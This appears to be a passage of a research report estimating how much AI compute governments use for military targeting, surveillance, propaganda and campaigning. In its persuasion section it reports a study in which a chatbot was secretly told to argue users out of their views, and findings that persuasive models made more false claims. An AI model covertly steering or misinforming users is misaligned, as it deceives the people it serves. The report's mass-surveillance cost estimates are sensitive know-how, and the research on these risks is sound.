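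A full government takeover of the AI companies hadn't happened by late October, when Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) was still calling for one. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against a takeover and says that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control. The history of computing partly supports R Street, since the US government never owned most of the chip industry, even when it was the main customer.

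Researchers who study a government takeover of AI development often treat it as one of several possibilities. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four futures: a US national project, continued private development with light regulation, an international halt, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI. They doubt that light regulation can last, because they expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes more important militarily and economically. But in a halt or a standoff, states could have enormous influence over AI while using very little computing themselves. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes a government takeover and asks how to make it safer.

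Forecasts of when AI will match people can give a rough idea of how likely a government takeover is, if we add a guess about how the government would respond. In February 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of such AI by 2029, according to the scorecard. If there is a one-in-three chance that the US government would then take over, the chance of a takeover by this route is about 8%. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. With the same guess about the government, the chance of a takeover is 12–22%. The one-in-three figure is only an illustration, and the results depend on it as much as on the AI forecasts.

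### What could produce a majority

The quickest way for governments to control half of the world's AI compute would be to take over existing data centres, and only the United States could do this alone. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If that is still true, the US government could reach half by commandeering two thirds of the compute in the country. It has some legal powers to direct industry, though the notes to *AI 2027* predict a "huge political and legal nightmare" if company bosses resisted.

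A takeover may also become easier to organise. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would have about 80% within five years, so the government could get a majority by controlling what those two companies do. But seizing their computing could deter the investors who pay for new chips. America's biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing in 2026, and the government would have to replace any of that spending lost as a result.

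A major war could raise the state share of AI computing above half through spending as well as seizure. US defence spending reached about 38% of output in 1944. If world military spending rose from 2.5% of output to 10%, it would be about $11.5 trillion, and 8% of that would match companies' present AI spending. Governments might find it harder to obtain the chips than to pay for them. In *AI 2027*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, so a war over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply. Governments would then have to rely on the chips already installed.

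A slump in commercial investment alone seems unlikely to bring companies' AI spending down to the level of states'. With states spending $46 billion a year, companies would have to cut their spending by 95%. If states tripled their spending, companies would still have to cut theirs by 86%. The chips that companies had already bought would keep running, although bankrupt owners might sell them cheaply to governments.

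Armed forces could also pay for AI by spending less on soldiers and conventional weapons. If companies' spending stayed flat, states would account for most spending on AI computing once a third of the world's military budgets went to it. Aschenbrenner expects the whole US arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s, which would free a great deal of money. But much of the replacement would be drones, missiles and the factories to make them, so data centres would get only part of the money.

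These changes could also happen together. If companies' AI spending fell by half, armed forces would need to put about a sixth of their budgets into AI computing to match it. That is still more than 16 times the share of its budget that the Pentagon was spending on all AI when Scharre gave his interview.

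## Military systems in use

Armed forces use AI to pick targets, steer drones, sort intelligence and write memos. Software that helps decide whom or what to attack gets the most attention, but it needs little computing. This helps explain how states can fight wars with AI while using only about 2% of the world's AI compute.

### From sensor to strike

The best-documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence on a single map and lets staff choose targets and order strikes from it. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

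The chain begins with sensor data. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed Maven data from 179 sources. Such sources include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents. Analysts used to consult them on separate systems, sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said analysts spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it.

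Computer-vision models then search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each one, which staff can confirm or correct. Developers usually train these models on images that people have labelled, and score them on how many objects they find and how many of their finds are wrong. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose rate fell below 30% in snow. The models have probably improved since.

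The next step is ranking. Commanders can ask for a list of targets of one type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, in order of importance. Large language models help by looking for patterns in thousands of detections and answering analysts' questions in ordinary English. Anthropic's Claude did this work from late 2024, though Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that it was one part of a much larger system. (The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over the terms of use.)

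Another algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons for each target, and staff compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. According to press reports that The Decoder summarises, Maven also takes account of weapon stocks and past results against similar targets, and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. An officer then approves the target and orders the attack on the same screen. Afterwards the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

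Amazon's cloud hosts Maven, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* by RUSI, a defence think tank in London. The system runs on classified networks, so it can use only the few language models that companies have installed there.

The Pentagon and its supporters mostly judge the whole targeting chain on speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast, and that language models had made it five times as fast again. CSIS believes this speed needn't reduce the quality of judgement. That may be right, but none of these figures measures how often the system leads officers to attack the wrong target.

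### The war with Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that these included over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

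Nobody has published how many of these targets Maven found. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credited the system with helping to strike all 13,000. But during the war, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well it was performing. US planners had years before the war to list fixed sites in Iran, so some of the first day's pace probably came from ordinary preparation.

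On that first day a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and US intelligence maps didn't show that it had become a school. Officials told the New York Times that human error was more likely to be the cause than new technology. RUSI also blames people for the error, but considers it almost certain that AI tools helped track the target, model the strike or choose the weapon.

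These accounts are compatible. An outdated map would also have misled people working more slowly, but they would have had more time to look at recent pictures of the site. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". But Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House fears that officers will come to rely on the machine and approval will become a formality. Outsiders would need to know how long officers spent on each target and how often they rejected one to decide between these views, and the Pentagon has released neither figure.

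The war made Maven more popular inside the armed forces, and its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Staff now also use it for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Stanley told Harper's conference audience that the department was good at tactical uses but didn't yet understand its supply chains well enough to sustain a war for 90 or 180 days.

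### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military (IDF) used two systems in Gaza that dealt with people and buildings. In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published accounts by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. High scorers became potential targets, and the list reached 37,000 names, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the accounts.

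The officers said the army knew that Lavender was only 90% accurate. If that means a tenth of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants, the list wrongly included 3,700 people. The officers also said they often checked little more than whether the target was a man. One told +972, as quoted by The Conversation, that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target". At that rate, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours.

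The Gospel suggests places to strike by combining satellite images, phone data and informants' reports. When an analyst is interested in a person, it may point to a building linked to that person. In Gaza, that building was probably often the family home, according to *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024).

The IDF denies that Lavender is a list of people the army may attack. In a statement published in The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the IDF describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the definitions in international law.

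The IDF and the officers agree that software combined data about people and that humans made the final decision, but they disagree about how carefully the humans checked. Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did under pressure. Opinio Juris argues that the tools could have been a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine, if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate every suggestion. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take about 460 analysts one working week. That sounds possible for a large intelligence service, although another Israeli officer told Middle East Eye that human review of every target was "not feasible at all".

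RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, and that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems. Several people with direct experience reported hasty review, so that evidence is hard to dismiss, though the exact figures deserve less confidence.

Lavender would have needed almost no AI compute to produce its scores. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) notes that Lavender and the Gospel are not foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. If Lavender had a million parameters, an ordinary laptop could score Gaza's roughly 2.3 million people in under a minute. Collecting, transcribing and translating the intelligence behind the scores would take far more computing. So a state can make life-and-death decisions about a whole population with a model too small to show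 up in any count of chips.

### Drones in Ukraine

Chatham House describes Ukraine as an "AI war lab", where both armies use AI to help make decisions and to expand their drone operations. Pilots steer most small attack drones by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Jamming often cuts the connection as the drone approaches its target. With onboard guidance, the pilot still chooses the target and marks it on the screen, but a small computer on the drone then compares successive camera images and steers towards it. The drone therefore doesn't need the radio link for the last part of its flight.

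Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Outsiders cannot check those rates against public data, and the rates probably vary a lot with weather and jamming.

This guidance runs on chips inside the drone, which don't count as AI compute here. Training the models does use data centres, but only a little of their capacity. Reuters reported in 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected 2 million hours of drone video. A developer with 100 H100s could train a vision model on one image from each second of that video in about four days, assuming 3 trillion operations per image and chips running at a third of their peak speed.

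Ukraine's advantage comes mainly from experience. Chatham House cites reports that Ukrainian drones routinely outperform Western ones, and notes that Gulf states and the US military have asked Ukrainian specialists for help against Iranian drones. This supports Paul Scharre's view that armies gain more from learning to use AI than from buying the most AI.

### China

Much less is known about AI in China's armed forces. Under its doctrine of civil–military fusion, the government expects private companies to help modernise the military, so some military computing probably happens in companies' data centres. *Harnessed Lightning*, a Georgetown study of Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, found AI purchases for autonomous vehicles, surveillance, maintenance, electronic warfare, simulation and target recognition. These are much the same uses as in the United States. However, purchasing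 records don't show whether the systems work or whether soldiers use them.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted a freely downloadable model from Meta to answer questions about military intelligence. The adapted model, ChatBIT, had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and the researchers trained it further on only 100,000 military dialogues. They reported that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured performance or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. If the report is accurate, the researchers needed very little computing to get a military model because Meta had already done most of the training.

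### Office work

The most widely used military AI in the United States is a set of ordinary chatbots. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil portal to about 3 million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Users can work with sensitive but unclassified information. The military version of ChatGPT is for planning, policy, logistics and administration, such as filling out travel forms.

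James Mazol, a senior official, said in September that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Only about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI when the present administration took office. The same week as Harper, Graham reported that another official had given a higher figure of more than 2 million users in one week (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If both figures measure the same thing, they can't both be right, because the portal can't have more users in one week than it has had in total.

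Staff have also built 100,000 agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. Agents can use much more computing than a person typing questions. Stanley said the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because the department lacks the capacity to run it. He wants staff to use models no larger than a task needs, which would limit the military's share of computing.

### Who runs the American programmes

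The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group looks for promising drones and software to coordinate them, and tests both with their makers. It absorbed Replicator, an earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, mainly for the Pacific. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* quotes an official calling the group a "pathfinder". The group would receive nearly all the drone money in the 2027 budget request.

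In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would combine the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer and have some of the powers of a separate service. According to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), Hegseth said that Ukraine had shown the need for a system that can adapt quickly, and that no single type of drone wins wars. He wants soldiers and engineers to improve designs together, and is creating new military careers in robotics.

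The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. A memo of 30 November says it should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and asks for a leader to be nominated by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this kind requires a law from Congress, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass one.

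The Super Intelligence Office manages the Pentagon's general AI tools and Maven, its best-known AI system. The office was called the Chief Digital and AI Office until this autumn, and was renamed after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The new name doesn't mean that the office has AI more capable than people. Vincent reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that the office has removed most of its leaders' names from its website and that Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who directs Maven. Given this secrecy, the Pentagon is unlikely to reveal how many chips Maven uses.

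### How much computing these tasks need

We can still estimate the scale from the tasks. The figures below are new and very rough, and compare the computing each task uses with the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025.

| Task | H100-equivalents in constant use | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision models watch 1,000 drone feeds | 45 | 0.0003% |
| Half a million staff each use $20 of computing a month | 7,000 | 0.04% |
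| Speech models transcribe a billion minutes of calls a day | 7,000 | 0.04% |
| A developer trains one large model on 100,000 chips for three months a year | 25,000 | 0.2% |
| Half a million staff each use $200 of computing a month | 68,000 | 0.4% |
| A million agents search software for weaknesses | 100,000 | 0.6% |
| A large general model watches a million video feeds | 300,000 | 1.9% |

The first row is based on 1 trillion operations per image and 30 images a second. The last row is based on one image a second and 200 trillion operations per image, about what a model with 100 billion active parameters might need. Both are calculated for chips running at a third of peak speed. The office rows use the rental price of $2 an hour. In the transcription row, a chip transcribes speech 100 times as fast as people speak, and in the agent row, ten agents run on each chip.

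The supply of weapons limits how much targeting is useful. An air force with bombs for 13,000 targets gains little from finding 100,000. Cyber operations and intelligence analysis have no such limit, because there is always more software to search and more video to watch. In both, as in the contest models, each side's extra agents give the other a reason to run more. Simulation could grow in the same way. RUSI notes that the US military already uses AI to generate large numbers of scenarios for training exercises.

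Heavy military demand for data centres would probably come from the activities that outsiders see least. Officials publicise fast bombing campaigns and journalists investigate what happened to the victims, but intelligence agencies rarely describe how they search intercepted calls or foreign networks. The published cases may therefore understate how much computing military AI uses. The 2% estimate doesn't depend on these cases, because it comes from budgets and the world's supply of chips.

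Mazol said the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, which is one reason it wants its own. If it trained only small vision models there, a few thousand chips would be plenty. A general model trained from the start on classified intelligence would need far more, because its developers would also have to run experiments before the final training run.

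## Surveillance, propaganda and campaigning

Governments also use AI to watch their own populations, censor what people write and spread propaganda, and parties use it to win votes. Together these political uses probably take between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. Even such a small share is a concern, because a language model could read 10,000 words a day from each of a billion people using about 0.2% of the world's AI compute.

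### Watching a population

The best-documented case of mass surveillance is in Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government detained an estimated one million Uyghurs and other Muslims from 2017. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's mobile app in 2019 and found that it directed officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door.

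Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year show that in one week of June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Police sent 15,683 of them to re-education camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. Large language models did not yet exist, and matching records against a list of rules takes very little computing. The main expense was the thousands of officers who gathered the data and acted on the lists.

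Censorship in China works mostly through companies. Social media platforms are responsible for what their users post, so they pay for the filters and moderators, and the chips they use look like any other company's. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public must also make sure the output reflects "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. The government thus decides what the models may say about politics, even though companies pay for nearly all the computing.

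Other states use similar tools. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. The Guardian reported in 2025 that Israeli military intelligence kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, with enough data in the Netherlands for about 200 million hours of audio. If one chip transcribes speech 100 times as fast as people talk, a thousand H100s could transcribe all of it in under three months. Microsoft later ended part of the service on ethical grounds, according to Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*

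US law limits how agencies may spy on Americans directly, but they can buy data about Americans from brokers. Privacy International quotes Anthropic's warning that AI can assemble such scattered data into a full picture of anyone's life. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, but its chief executive doubts that a model could enforce such a ban by itself, because it can't determine whether the records it is given describe Americans or foreigners, or whether those people agreed to share them.

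US immigration officials already combine data in this way. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, software that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. If all of that money went on renting chips for a year, it would pay for about 1,700 H100-equivalents, or 0.01% of the world's running AI compute. ICE officers also use a phone app to identify people from photographs of their faces. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for Hamas.

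### The cost of reading everything

Secret police have usually been able to collect far more than they could read. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 people. At that ratio, a country of a billion people would need more than 5 million employees. A language model could do most of the reading instead. The following calculation, which is new, gives a rough idea of how much computing that would take.

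Suppose a state collects 10,000 words a day from each of a billion people. Few people write that much, so the total would have to include some of their phone calls. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 1.3 tokens per word, the state has 1.3 × 10^13 tokens to read each day. A model with 30 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for any given token) needs about two operations for each of them, or 6 × 10^10 per token:

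1.3 × 10^13 tokens × 6 × 10^10 operations per token = 7.8 × 10^23 operations a day

In 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than 8-bit and half as fast, an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. At 30% of that speed, it performs about 2.6 × 10^19 operations a day. The state would need about 30,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of the 16 million running at the end of 2025. At $2 an hour each, they would cost about $530 million a year, or 53 cents per person.

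The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions:

| Change to the calculation | H100-equivalents | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30,000 | 0.2% |
| Chips use 8-bit arithmetic | 15,000 | 0.1% |
| A model with 1 billion active parameters reads everything and passes on 1% | 1,300 | 0.01% |
| A tenth of the words are speech that needs transcribing | 77,000 | 0.5% |
| All the words are speech | 490,000 | 3.1% |
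| The model has 300 billion active parameters | 300,000 | 1.9% |
| The model writes a token of reasoning for every token it reads | 330,000 | 2.1% |

The speech rows use the same transcription speed as before, and the last row assumes that a model uses chips a tenth as efficiently when writing as when reading. A state with limited money would probably choose the small model that passes on 1%, since almost nothing people write interests the police.

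Reading the messages is only the first step. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, the police would have a million false leads a day and far too few officers to follow them up. But a government that doesn't mind mistakes could use the lists to decide who may travel or hold a job. If people knew it was reading their messages and became more careful, it might not need to act on the lists at all.

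The state share can badly understate how much AI matters politically. A government that went from reading almost nothing to reading everything would change life for a billion people, but the state share would rise only from about 2% to 2.2%. Outsiders might not notice, because the 30,000 H100s needed draw about 44 megawatts, no more than an ordinary data centre.

### Influence operations

Much of what outsiders know about how covert propagandists use AI comes from the companies whose models they use. OpenAI, for example, bans the accounts it finds and describes them in public reports. These reports are detailed, but OpenAI can most easily detect propagandists who use ChatGPT, and the careful ones are presumably harder to catch.

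Early influence operations that used AI had poor results. Analysts rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, from 1 for a campaign that stays in one small community to 6 for one that could cause violence or a change of policy. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed scored above 2. OpenAI (2025) found that a later Russian network had AI newsreaders on YouTube and TikTok, but its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025.

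The largest effort OpenAI has described is Chinese. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The YouTube videos OpenAI traced to the campaign had at most four views each.

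The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics. For example, operators spread a fake obituary of a living dissident and filed thousands of false complaints to get another's account restricted. They ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. An American company can't ban anyone from using these models, and its refusal to help seems to have done little to hinder the campaign against Takaichi.

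Using AI to write posts doesn't seem to determine whether people read them. OpenAI found that some posts from a Russian-linked network had tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch had almost none, mainly because some accounts were more popular than others. A shortage of text never limited such campaigns. About three H100s running the 30-billion-parameter model could write 10,000 words a day for each of 10,000 fake accounts, even if the model wrote text only a tenth as efficiently as it reads it.

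Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 did better by getting established organisations to spread their material. OpenAI rated one of them, a Russian operation in Latin America, at 5 on the Breakout Scale, the first it had rated at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events that celebrated Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Polish news site reported the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

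These Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also ran a fake research centre, whose articles seem to have been written mostly by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). AI helped the Iranian operation more, which invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in small outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago.

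Some propaganda is about AI computing itself. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably Chinese, that posted comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans already believed this, so it would be hard to show that the posts made a difference.

### Campaigns and elections

Parties also use AI openly. Wired reported that campaigns made more than 50 million calls in cloned voices before India's 2024 election, often so that a local politician could appear to greet each voter by name. If each call lasted a minute and a chip could produce speech 100 times as fast as people talk, the computing would have cost less than $20,000.

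The AI engineer Takahiro Anno received 154,638 votes when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with a campaign about digital democracy. His party, Team Mirai, won 11 seats in Japan's lower house in 2026 with 3.8 million votes, according to *Synthetic political actors*. Candidates who offered an AI as the politician have done much worse. "AI Steve" got 179 votes in Britain, and a chatbot called VIC got 327 in an American mayoral race.

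Voters also ask chatbots about politics, but not often. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These Anthropic figures appear in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Because so few people raise the subject, a company or government that wanted to change votes through a general chatbot would have to bring it up itself.

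### What makes AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for one side of one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group. Conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

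The researchers also measured what made models more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, for open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

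Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Good post-training and a good prompt both did more than a tenfold increase in training compute, so a party with few chips isn't at much of a disadvantage. When the researchers used a second model to pick the replies, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. (The model that did the picking was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system needed more computing than the small model alone.)

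*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the reader weren't clearly more persuasive than generic ones. This gives some reason to doubt the common fear that a state will use what it knows about each citizen to write irresistible propaganda for them. Surveillance data seems much more useful for finding opponents than for changing their minds.

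Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a system combining all the most persuasive methods would move opinions by 16 points, or 26 among people who disagreed at the start, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors look like a side effect of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

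Hause Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on voters, published in Nature in December 2025 and summarised in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The effect exceeded 10 points in a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, where opinions were presumably less fixed. The team also ran the experiment in Canada and Poland, and in all three countries the models made more false claims when they supported right-leaning candidates.

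### Newer experiments

AI can now out-persuade professional persuaders in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made a model write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

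Getting people to act seems to take a different skill from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a short conversation with an AI model made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points in another. The models and prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and telling a model to use facts worked worst. The effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause, so a party might gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to act than by arguing with opponents.

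All these participants were in paid studies and had agreed to a conversation. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life, using a chatbot they built that 3,160 American voters used for several months. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

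Secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In terms of a vote on the policy, the shifts were roughly 1 percentage point (too small to distinguish from zero) and 21 points. The chatbot found an opportunity to persuade in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw an argument at all. This rarity can't fully explain the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did see an argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations, so passing remarks also persuade much less than open argument.

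Participants who had the secret version also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which would discourage a company from trying this. Suspicion may also make a chatbot less persuasive, as the title of *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) indicates. Neither problem would worry a government much if it controlled every chatbot its citizens could use. Such a government could also have the chatbot leave facts out instead of adding arguments. This experiment didn't test omission, which would be harder to notice.

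### What could drive demand up

Persuasion could use more computing if rivals tried to outdo each other. AI's advantage over debaters came from the amount it wrote, so each campaign has a reason to write more than the other. Picking the best of 12 replies also means generating all 12. But persuasion takes very little computing to begin with. If a conversation takes 20,000 tokens, counting what the model rereads before each reply, talking once to each of 160 million American voters would take about 20 H100s for a year and cost $360,000. Even if the model wrote all those tokens 12 times, at a tenth of the efficiency of reading, the cost would be only around $43 million.

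The value of winning limits what campaigns will spend, as in the contest models. OpenSecrets estimated that the 2024 US federal elections cost about $16 billion. Half of that would rent just under 3% of the AI compute that was running at the end of 2025, and campaigns would have to give up most of their television advertising to pay for it. They would also run out of people willing to talk, because voters have limited free time.

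Video is a stronger reason to doubt that political control takes little computing. Outside estimates put the number of surveillance cameras in China at 500 million or more. A large general model that looked at one image a second from each of them would need about 150 million H100-equivalents, more than nine times all the AI computing running at the end of 2025. Small chips inside the cameras could discard the 99% of images in which nothing happens. The remaining 1% would still need 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the 2025 total, which is several times the best estimate of what all states use today.

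There is no public evidence that any state does this. Smaller models can already recognise faces and number plates, and messages and location data probably reveal more about a person per chip used. But a government might well want a system that can answer any question about what happened on any street, and China could afford one. At $2 an hour each, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would cost about $26 billion a year, roughly an eighth of what the Chinese government spends on internal security.

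## What armed forces require of the models they buy

The Pentagon provides only a small part of the leading AI developers' revenue, but in 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits on the use of its models, the government tried to end the company's work for every federal agency and defence contractor. So far this pressure has changed contracts and special government versions of models much more than the models the public uses.

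### From a buyer's aims to a model's behaviour

A buyer can influence what a model does through its training data, feedback on its answers, and instructions and rules for its use, or by choosing a different supplier.

Developers often adapt a general model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that similar text becomes more likely in its answers. In 2024 Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy. It offered the result, Defense Llama, for planning operations, which ordinary chatbots often refuse to help with. In one advertisement, the model recommended bombs for destroying a building. The Intercept showed the advertisement to weapons experts, who found serious faults in the advice. Fine-tuning had apparently led the model to answer questions about air strikes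 but had not made it good at planning them.

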